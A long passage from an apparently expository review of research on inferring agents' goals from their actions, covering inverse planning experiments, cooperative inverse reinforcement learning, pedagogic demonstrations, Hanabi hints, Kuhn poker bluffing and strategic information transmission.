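The same push suggests helping if Small is heading for the flower and hindering if Small is heading for the tree. Either way, there is also a 50% chance that Large just wants the flower and Small was in the way. An observer who doesn't know where Small is heading would give helping and hindering about 25% each. If Small's own steps had already made the flower 80% likely to be its goal, helping would be 38% likely and hindering 11%. The full model also infers both agents' goals together from everything they do.

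### Planning against visual cues

To see whether people make such inferences, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of 24 scenarios in the maze. Half of the scenarios included a boulder that Large could move. Participants saw each 16-frame video in full and cut off at three earlier points, for a total of 96 stimuli. After each one, they chose one of four goals for Large (flower, tree, help or hinder) and rated their confidence.

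The rival model used ten visual cues and no planning. The cues included Large's distance from Small and from each object, and whether those distances were changing. Ullman and colleagues used regression to fit this model to the participants' average answers. The table gives each model's correlation with those answers.

| Large's goal | Planning model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
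| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The overall figures are close because the cue model was slightly better at recognising when Large wanted an object, although it was much worse on the social goals. The two models separated social goals from object goals equally well (0.84 for both), but the cue model was worse at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation with people's answers was 0.44, compared with 0.73 for the planning model. In many scenes where people were confident that Large was helping or confident that it was hindering, the cue model gave the two roughly equal probability.

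One scenario starts out as ambiguous as the push in the example above. Large walks over both objects, so it might want either of them. Then it steps off and blocks Small's path. After that step, people's judgments and the planning model's inferences both shifted strongly toward hindering. The cue model's inferences shifted the same way, but eight frames later they still did not clearly favor hindering over helping.

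The cue model also transferred badly. When it was trained on scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one, its correlation with people's answers was 0.42. When the training and test sets were swapped, the correlation was 0.36. Moving a boulder out of another agent's way looks nothing like pushing that agent along, though both can raise the agent's expected reward.

The comparison somewhat favored the planning model. The list of cues included Small's distance from each object but not whether Small was getting closer to it, and a cue model with that information might have distinguished helping from hindering better. Ullman and colleagues also chose the range of some of the planning model's settings because it fitted the data well. The correlations measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about an agent's goal.

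People and the planning model disagreed in one case. Small was about to reach the room with the flower when Large came up from behind, pushed it one step forward and went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it as help because Small hardly needed the push and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach, while the model's helper acts only if there is some chance of success.

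An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence against explanations based on simple motion cues, because it kept the motion fixed. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) modelled chasing and fleeing by giving an agent that wants to approach another more reward as the shortest path between them shrinks, and an agent that wants to avoid the other more reward as that path grows. Twenty people at MIT watched 56 short animations of two dots moving near a wall with gaps in it, and judged whether each dot was approaching the other, avoiding it, or doing something they couldn't determine.

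In three of the seven layouts, the dots moved along identical paths and only the gaps in the wall changed. People's judgments changed with the gaps, as the planning model predicted. The model based on motion cues gave the same answer for all three, since it counted any movement towards the other dot as evidence of approach. In another pair of layouts, the red dot moved towards the green dot either with or without an exit behind it. People were confident that it was approaching when there was an exit, presumably because a dot trying to escape would have used it, and unsure when there wasn't.

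Baker and colleagues also tried two versions of the planning model. In the first, each agent expects the other to move at random, and in the second, each agent uses the other's goal to predict its moves. Both versions fitted people's answers, so the experiment does not show whether people assumed that the dots were reasoning about each other.

Neural networks trained on many examples are now a stronger alternative to planning models than hand-picked cues are. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such network, SocialGNN, with SIMPLE, an inverse planning model that includes a physics simulator. The test used 100 animations in which two agents with a friendly, neutral or adversarial relation moved around and sometimes dragged objects. The 200 human participants identified the relation correctly 89% of the time.

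SocialGNN did worst on scenes in which two agents pulled the same object towards different corners. It got the relation wrong in every such scene, often labelling the agents as collaborators, because two agents attached to one object move together whether they are carrying it or fighting over it. SIMPLE got the relation right in 91% of these scenes. It simulates what two agents with a given pair of goals would do, and the jerky movement of a tug-of-war does not match how partners would move.

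SIMPLE was less accurate at identifying an agent's exact goal. In the same scenes it was right 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It sometimes judged that an agent that wanted the object for itself was deliberately thwarting the other. It also started with a planner and a physics engine, while SocialGNN had to learn everything from a few hundred videos. Still, Ying and colleagues show that correlated movement can make conflicting goals look like shared ones.

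### What the helper knows

Whether an action counts as help also depends on what the agent knew. If Large doesn't know which object Small wants, an observer can't infer from a push whether Large is kind, because a helper and a hinderer would be equally likely to push either way.

*The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether infants take this into account. Ninety 10-month-olds watched a puppet show with a lion and two elephants. The lion repeatedly reached through a wall and took the same toy, either a flower or a duck. Then doors blocked the openings. One elephant lifted the door to the toy the lion had taken before, and the second elephant lifted the door to the other toy. An experimenter then held up both elephants and recorded which one the infant reached for.

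The elephants' actions were the same for all the infants. The researchers varied whether the lion had shown a preference by choosing between two toys, and whether the elephants had been on stage to see it.

| Toys available to the lion at first | Elephants present at first | Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the earlier toy |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| Two | No | 14 of 30 |
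| One | Yes | 14 of 30 |

Infants favoured an elephant only when the lion had a preference and the elephants could have known about it. A full inverse planning model predicts this pattern. To judge an elephant, the observer has to infer the lion's preference, then work out what the elephant could have inferred from what it saw.

The closest alternative is a simpler model in which infants assume that everyone knows what the infants themselves know. It predicts a preference in the second row of the table as well as the first. The data favoured the full model by 187 to 1 when each model had to predict a specific proportion of infants, but by only 5.8 to 1 when the models just had to predict whether infants would favour one elephant. So the evidence that infants track the elephants' knowledge is moderate and depends heavily on the choices of the 30 infants in the second group.

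There is also doubt about whether infants prefer helpers at all. The original evidence came from a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in which one character bumped a struggling climber up a hill and another bumped it down. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* offered the simpler explanation that infants may have liked the character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

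*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a much larger study by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, later repeated the hill experiment across many laboratories and did not find the preference. About 49% of the infants chose the helper, which is no different from chance. The study did not repeat the puppet show with the doors, which avoids the bouncing problem because both elephants did the same thing. But the puppet experiment had 30 infants per group and needs to be replicated before we can conclude that infants reason this way. The adult results do not depend on the infant experiment.

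### Who is working with whom

With three or more agents, an observer has to work out who is on whose side. Three agents can form one team, any two can team up without the third, or each can act alone. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extended inverse planning to this problem, using a game in which hunters chase stags and hares on a grid. A hunter can catch a hare alone, for 1 point. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters arriving at the same moment, and they share 20 points.

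The observer's hypotheses are now about team structure. For hunters on the same team, the model plans as though a single agent controlled all of them and maximised their total reward. For a hunter acting alone, it finds the best reply to what the others are doing. The model can also combine these two operations to describe two hunters who cooperate to beat a third. Under each structure, the softmax rule gives a probability for every move, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each structure from the moves it sees.

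Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. At three points in each scene, they rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. The model's ratings closely matched theirs, and one move was often enough to reveal the teams. The model's ratings also shifted when participants changed their minds. In one scene, two hunters seemed about to corner a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and both the model and the participants then rated the pair as unlikely to be cooperating.

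In one scene, people were quicker than the model to see two hunters as a team. The model had started with every structure equally likely, and its answers came closer to people's when Shum and colleagues raised the prior probability of cooperation. Participants showed the same tendency to expect help when the agents were unfamiliar news stations.

The participants also predicted each hunter's next move, and the model's predictions correlated with theirs above 0.7. A model that assumed hunters always responded to one another out of self-interest did worse, so the assumption about goals affected these predictions too.

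These results do not distinguish shared goals from shared plans. A selfish hunter who expects a partner to go for the stag should go too, since half a stag is worth 10 points and a hare is worth 1. The model's lone hunters cannot reason this way because they treat the others as having no strategy. The model therefore attributes any coordinated hunt to a team. An observer who used it on real hunters could correctly conclude that two of them were working together but be wrong to expect either to sacrifice anything for the other.

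Shum and colleagues point out two more limits. In all their scenes, working together meant moving to the same place, so a simple rule based on whether the hunters were getting closer to one another might have done well too. The amount of computation also increases greatly as the number of agents grows.

### Where the hypotheses come from

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the list of goals and possible actions. In everyday life, observers have to think of these themselves, and which ones they consider can change their conclusion. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people at a food truck who share one burrito. If they could easily have bought two, sharing suggests that they are close. If the truck had only one left, sharing is much weaker evidence of closeness.

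Their model gives a joint action two costs, physical effort and social discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Risk is how much an action, such as biting from the same burrito, exposes the two people to each other. I is how intimate their relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. With γ = 1, an action with a risk of 10 causes 9 units of discomfort for two near-strangers (I = 0.1) and only 1 for a close couple (I = 0.9). An observer can infer from the action that the people are close, that they badly wanted the food, or that the alternatives would have taken a lot of effort. Learning that one of these is true makes the others less necessary as explanations.

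Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose actions the pair could have taken instead and to score each one for effort and risk. A separate inverse planning model then made the inferences. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, the combination captured people's judgments about desires, surroundings and relationships in everyday stories. *AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the process by proposing a model of the agent's goals and beliefs for each question and adjusting it as needed.

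The burrito model assumes common goals by treating the two people as a single agent with one set of desires. This suits friends sharing lunch, but the model cannot represent one of them resenting the arrangement. Generating the list of alternatives automatically does not remove the assumption about how their goals relate, which is still part of the planning model's structure.

### Agents who make mistakes

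One objection to inverse planning is that people often act irrationally. The softmax rule allows for only one kind of error, in which the agent knows the value of every action but occasionally picks a worse one. Real agents also forget things, plan badly and misremember their goals.

This matters for judging help, because a clumsy helper and a competent hinderer can make the same move. In the example with the flower and the tree, suppose that Small wants the tree and Large pushes Small left, towards the flower. If helping and hindering were equally likely before the push, the odds after it are 27 to 1 in favour of hindering. If one in ten of Large's moves is a random slip, the odds fall to about 10 to 1.

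Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model that includes three kinds of mistake. The agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It can start acting after planning only a few steps ahead, and so miss an obstacle further on. It can also carry out an action it did not intend. The observer still applies Bayes' rule, but with a more realistic account of how goals lead to actions.

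In the first experiment, an agent in a maze wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the agent used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem and then couldn't open the second. Participants concluded at once that it wanted the red gem, even though that gem was now out of reach. So did the new model. The standard softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, now the only gem the agent could reach without a key, because a planner who could see the whole maze would never have wasted the key if it had wanted the red gem.

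In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", participants thought the goal was "pear". The standard model ranked "reap" above "pear" because it was fewer moves away.

Across all the videos, the new model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 for the gems (18 participants) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 participants). These correlations were higher than those for the standard model or for versions that left out one kind of mistake. But the simpler models did slightly better on the gem videos in which the only mistakes were unintended steps.

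Participants could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, even without understanding the mistake. They noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the gem videos that contained a mistake and 70% of the block videos, but they rarely recognized unintended actions as unintended.

Alanqary and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the objection about rationality, at least for one agent pursuing its own goal. They did not test helping or hindering, where the observer would have to consider mistakes by both agents, including a helper's mistakes about what the other agent wants. Allowing for more kinds of mistake also has a drawback, because each one gives the observer another way to explain an action without changing its mind about the goal.

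A second objection, which a theory of mistakes does not answer, is that agents may take account of the observer. Ullman and colleagues let Large reason about what Small wants and will do, but deliberately did not let Small reason about what Large thinks of it. Neither agent considers the person watching the video. The hunters, the dots and the gem collector also act as if nobody were watching, but an agent that knows it is being watched may choose an action partly because of what the observer will conclude from it.

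## Observed agents that share the observer's goal

Plan recognition, the part of agent modelling that infers goals and plans from actions, distinguishes cases by whether the agent knows it is being watched and whether it wants the observer to understand or misread its actions. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates and means its actions to be understood. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) credits this distinction to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981). *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and deliberately obstructs the observer.

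An agent's goal determines what an observer can conclude from its actions. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes a planner for agents watched by both friendly and hostile observers. The friendly observer ends up with the set of possible goals that the agent wanted to convey, while the hostile observer ends up with a set that reveals nothing about the true goal.

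Albrecht and Stone found that the vast majority of plan recognition methods are for the keyhole case. The inverse planning models of mazes and stag hunts are also for this case. A keyhole model can miss part of what an agent reveals when the agent shares the observer's goal and knows it is being observed.

### What a shared goal adds to an action

Suppose a robot wants to learn whether walking on the grass in a park is allowed, so it watches a person cross. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of people, neither of whom walks on the grass if it is forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who only wants to get across, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A teaching person also wants the robot to learn the rule, and so always takes the grass.

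Say the robot starts out 70% sure that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal person does this with probability 0.5 when grass is allowed and 1 when it isn't, so the robot's probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.3), or 0.54. A person who is teaching never takes the pavement when grass is allowed, so the robot's probability falls to 0.

The teaching person's choice reveals more because the person considers what the robot will conclude from it. When the two share a goal, the person benefits if the robot learns the right thing, and so has a reason to choose the clearer path. A robot that accounts for this can also learn from what the person did not do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that, in demonstrations generally, a shared understanding between actor and observer gives meaning to pauses, repetitions and exaggerations that would otherwise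 have none.

### Why the best demonstration is not the best performance

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent is doing the task about as well as it can. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this assumption is wrong when the agent is a person who wants a robot's help. They described the situation as a Markov game, a game played over time in which the players' joint actions change the state of the world. In each round, a human and a robot see the state s and choose actions. Both then receive the same reward,

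R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, though both know how likely each value was to begin with. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward without taking on the human's tastes: if the human wants coffee, the robot should help to get it, not start wanting coffee itself. Nothing in the rules tells the human to teach or the robot to learn, but the shared reward gives each a reason to.

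In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A human who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an expert demonstration. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. That is usually right, but not if θ is 0.49:

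| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by the same reasoning, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). The best demonstrator makes one of each throughout this range, while the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

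A robot that sees one of each and expects an expert will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. If it expects a teacher, it will conclude only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. It makes 50 of each either way, so the wrong assumption does no harm here. The benefit of teaching is also small in this example, where the total averaged over all values of θ rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Teaching mattered more in a simulated navigation task. A robot watched a human move around a grid, then took over from a random position. A human acting as an expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A human acting as a teacher visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, even though its learning algorithm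 did not account for teaching. It did best when it assumed the human would choose well but not perfectly. A robot that assumes perfect choices cannot distinguish between reward functions that share the same best path, and one that assumes random choices learns nothing from any path.

A person can sometimes signal a goal most clearly by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated human and robot preparing ingredients for a meal when only the human knows which meal to make. In one version, the meal is a sandwich or a soup. Both need bread and meat, but only the soup needs tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. Under the best pair of policies, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting wastes a turn, but preparing bread would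 leave the robot unsure, since the soup needs bread too. The pair made the right meal every time under these policies. When the human acted as if alone and the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, they failed up to half the time.

These solutions assume that the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance. Without that agreement, the robot might mistake the wait for hesitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent agents would reach it.

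### How people show rather than do

People do change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who picks a path j to convey a reward function R with probability

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

P_observing is the probability an observer would assign to R after seeing the path, if it thought the person was just doing the task. α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative paths.

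In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the correct goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. To reach a goal above and to the right, a person could go up first or right first. Going right first also fits a second goal in the lower right corner, so the model predicts that demonstrators will tend to go up first. On the two goals where the route mattered, demonstrators took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it. They also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model did not predict.

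In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and everyone knew which colours were safe. Some people were just doing the task, while others were trying to show which colours were safe. The people who were showing went out of their way to step on safe colours and often looped back over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. The loops might look like confusion to an observer who didn't know that they were teaching. The two groups earned about the same number of points, but a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the value of the colours more accurately from the people who were showing.

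*Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) studied people whose moves had to both advance a goal and signal it to a partner. In each of 80 pairs, one person, the principal, received a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to one room. The other, the helper, could move a block or pass. Two first moves can bring the goal equally close but differ in how much they reveal. In one layout, moving a blue block into the target room was consistent with 6 of the possible goals, while lifting a green block off a blue one was consistent with 12. Principals' useful first moves ruled out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have (p = 0.002). Helpers passed on over 40% of their first turns and less often later, probably because they were waiting for more evidence.

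### Instructions as well as actions

Partners who can talk reveal their goals sooner. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, modelled an outside observer who watches a human and a robot fetch one of four gems. The human can give the robot an instruction at the start. The model treats the two as a single agent with one plan, π_g, for each goal g, and applies Bayes' rule to the instruction u and the actions a₁, a₂, … together:

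P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × P(a₁ | π_g) × P(a₂ | π_g) × …

The language model GPT-3 supplies P(u | π_g), the probability that someone with that plan would give that instruction.

In one scene, the human can reach the green gem without help, and the other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door but doesn't say which gem they want. The request makes it unlikely that they want the green gem, because they wouldn't need help to reach it, or the red gem, because it is nearer the red door.

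The experiment had 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. At the first judgment, those who saw them gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51. The others gave it 0.23, about chance for four gems. By the last judgment, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92. The model's answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without.

The model assumes that the human wants the robot to succeed, so it cannot represent a misleading request. It can also perform badly when the human stands idle for a few extra steps. Because it assumes both partners already know the plan, it cannot interpret waiting as a signal the way the robot in the kitchen did.

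### Reading a partner's hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order. Players may communicate only through hints about the colour or number of a teammate's cards, which use up a limited supply of tokens.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a hint carries two kinds of information. One is its literal content, such as which cards are red. This content would be just as true if the partner had picked the hint at random. The other comes from the partner's decision to give that hint instead of doing something else.

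Their program, the Bayesian Action Decoder, keeps a "public belief", a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what all the players know. Every player can therefore compute the same one. Before each move, the program also chooses a rule, known to all, for what the player should do given each set of cards that the player might see. Once the player has acted, the update is

P(f | u) ∝ P(f) if the rule assigns action u to cards f, and 0 otherwise.

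The other players eliminate every set of cards for which the rule would have led to a different action. There are too many sets to check them all, so the program works from a sample and treats the cards as roughly independent.

Suppose one of your older cards is red, and your newest card has a 30% chance of being safe to play. Under the rule, your partner points out the red card if the newest card is safe, and discards otherwise. The hint therefore raises the probability that the newest card is safe from 30% to 100%, even though it refers only to the red card. If the rule were reversed, the same hint would lower the probability to 0%. A shared goal gives your partner a reason to be informative, but you need to know the rule to interpret the hint.

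With two players, the program averaged 24.17 points, about 9 more than the best earlier learning programs. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards can average about 24.9. The program's beliefs about the hidden cards were 40% less uncertain than beliefs based only on the literal content of hints.

The program achieved this score playing with a copy of itself. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bayesian Action Decoder and two later programs all score about 24 in two-player games of this kind, but that such programs do much worse in larger teams or with unfamiliar partners. A newer program designed to be more general scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

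Ramesh and colleagues also tested 17 language models. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored between what each model achieved with copies of itself. This may mean language models depend less on private conventions than specialised programs do. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

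The language models did not always use the information they had well. In ten games with the same deck, one model averaged 14.5 points when the prompt listed every possibility for each hidden card and 15.4 without that list. With a different prompt that included the list and told the model to work out the probabilities, it averaged 16.1. Game scores don't measure whether a model understood why its partner gave a hint, so *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) separately scores how well models infer the reasons behind hints.

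### When the observer is wrong about teaching

An observer who expects signals may see them where there are none. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen task, robots trained to expect teaching made the right meal over 90% of the time when the human taught them. They succeeded about 70% of the time when the human acted as if alone, and only about 40% when that human also made mistakes.

A learner can make two errors here: to assume teaching when there is none, or to miss it when it is there. Milli and Dragan proved that the first never gives a better result than the second, in any game where both players have the same payoff. Let H₀ be a literal person and H₁ a teaching one. Let R₀ be a learner who assumes that the person is literal and R₁ one who assumes that the person is teaching. If U is their shared payoff, then

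U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best reply to H₁, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. The second holds because the teacher changes behaviour only in ways that do at least as well with R₀. This step requires the teacher and learner to share a goal, because a teacher who gained from the learner's mistakes would change behaviour in ways that hurt the learner.

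The robot in the park starts out 70% sure that grass is allowed. Its chance of ending up with the right answer is as follows.

| | Person is teaching | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 100% | 65% |
| Robot assumes literal | 70% | 70% |

The theorem ranks the two mismatches by the robot's final result, which isn't enough to decide which assumption a learner should make. That depends on how much each mistake lowers the result and how likely the person is to be teaching. In this example, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching lowers the robot's result by 5 percentage points, and failing to notice teaching lowers it by 30. The robot would therefore do better on average by assuming teaching if the chance of it were more than 1 in 7.

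Milli and Dragan's results with human data support the literal assumption more strongly. They took the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured tile experiment and had each kind of learner guess which colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed teaching did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal learner. This was partly because 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the literal model. But in simulations, this mixture only reduced the teaching learner's accuracy to 90%, still better than the literal learner's. People must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways, and the literal learner was more robust to them. This is one task with about 60 people, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

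The obvious remedy is a model that predicts people's actions better. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed literal and teaching behaviour. It predicted the teachers' actions far better, but the learner's guesses about the colours did not improve. They give a small example of how prediction and inference can come apart. Agents with goal 1 took action A twice and action B once, and agents with goal 2 took B twice and C four times. Two models agree about goal 1 but not about goal 2:

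| | Chance of B under goal 1 | Chance of B under goal 2 | Chance of C under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times the probability that model 2 does. But if the observer starts with equal priors on the two goals, seeing an agent take B leaves the goals equally likely under model 1, while under model 2 it makes goal 2 twice as likely as goal 1. Two of the three agents who took B had goal 2, so model 2 gives the three agents' true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

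Model 2 infers the goals better only because its error offsets the error in the priors. The priors were equal, but six of the nine cases had goal 2. With priors of one third for goal 1 and two thirds for goal 2, model 1 would be better at both inferring the goals and predicting the actions. An observer with an accurate prior and an accurate model of behaviour does not face this conflict between inferring goals and predicting actions, but an observer learning from real people rarely has both.

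## Observed agents whose goals conflict with the observer's

An agent whose goals conflict with the observer's is worse off whenever the observer draws a correct conclusion and acts on it, so it has a reason to make its actions less informative. In the two-box game, a rival who expects the observer to work out the prize's location from its pointing can point at random instead. This has no drawback for the rival, and the observer learns nothing about where the prize is.

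Most actions have effects besides informing observers. A poker player bets on a strong hand because the bet can win money. To hide the hand's strength completely, the player would have to bet equally often with good and bad cards, which would waste much of the advantage of good cards. The agent therefore has to weigh the benefit of using what it knows against the harm of revealing it, and it usually reveals some information. A rational observer gives such an agent's actions less weight as evidence but seldom ignores them.

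### A bet in Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn worked out this balance exactly for a game with three cards, which we can call the jack, queen and king. Each of two players pays an ante of 1 and draws a card. The first player then bets 1 or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls, by betting 1 as well, or folds and loses the ante. After a pass, the second player may bet, and the first then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

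In equilibrium, the first player never opens with a bet when holding the queen, and bets with the jack one third as often as with the king. A bet with the jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the other player folds.

Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to have the jack or the king. If k is the probability of betting with the king, the probability of betting with the jack is k/3, so

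P(king | bet) = k / (k + k/3) = 3/4.

Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1. Folding also loses 1, the ante. The second player has learned something from the bet, but not enough to make calling better or worse than folding.

The opponent's bluffing rate produces this tie. If the first player bluffed less often, the second would do better to fold the queen every time, and bluffing would then become profitable. If the first player bluffed more often, the second would always call, and bluffs would lose money. The second player has to strike a similar balance, and does so by calling with the queen one third of the time. A player who bluffs with the jack faces a king half the time and loses 2. The other half of the time it faces a queen, which calls one time in three:

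½ × (−2) + ½ × (⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1) = −1.

Passing with the jack also loses 1, so the bluffer has no reason to bluff more or less.

k can be anything from 0 to 1. At k = 0 the first player always passes, so the pass reveals nothing. At k = 1 a player holding the queen who sees a pass knows that the first player has the jack. The first player loses an average of 1/18 per hand either way. So even an observer who knows all the payoffs of two opposed players can't tell from them how much the first action reveals.

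Now suppose the players are partners, and both win 1 if the second player, holding the queen, correctly names the first player's card. They can agree that the first player will bet with the king and pass with the jack. A bet then raises the probability of a king from 1/2 to 1, and the second player is always right. If the first player instead bet as in the poker equilibrium with k = 1, the second player would be right 5/6 of the time, because it would always be right when the first player had the king but only two thirds of the time when the first player had the jack. Betting only with the jack would work just as well as betting only with the king, so the partners need to know which rule they are using, as in Hanabi.

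### Messages when goals partly agree

Goals can also conflict to different degrees. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't check it.

In the standard example, the hidden fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action and wants it to equal that number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias, b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. The sender might be a manager who tells the finance office how much a project needs and hopes to get slightly more than that.

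Finance can't trust exact figures from the manager. If finance believed them, the manager would add b. If finance then subtracted b, the manager would add 2b, and so on. Rough categories can still be credible, because claiming the next category up would bring the manager too much money.

In equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals contains the number, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose number lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. This makes each interval longer than the previous one by 4b. If the first has length L, then N intervals have a total length of

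NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three are possible. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the receiver responds with actions of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73 respectively. A sender whose number is 0.30 would like an action of 0.35. The highest message would lead to 0.73, which is much too high, so the sender truthfully reports the middle interval.

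With b = 1/4, the expression equals 1 for two messages, but it must be less than 1, so only one message is possible. The receiver therefore learns nothing and chooses 0.5. The last column below shows how much the most informative set of messages reduces the receiver's average squared error, compared with ignoring the sender.

| Bias b | Largest number of messages | Reduction in the receiver's error |
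|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0% |

At b = 1/4, the sender and receiver still agree on much, since both want a higher action when the number is higher. Costless messages can therefore become useless well before goals are completely opposed. They can also be useless when goals nearly agree, because there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the sender and receiver would both prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they chose before the sender learned the number.

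### Why costly actions are different

If a firm asked job applicants how good they are, they would all say they were good, as noted in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. A burdensome action can be more convincing if the burden is greater for those who would be lying. Suppose being thought able is worth 10 to any applicant, and the burden of taking a hard course is 6 for an able applicant and 14 for a less able one. Only able applicants will take the course, so taking it is good evidence of ability even though every applicant wants the job.

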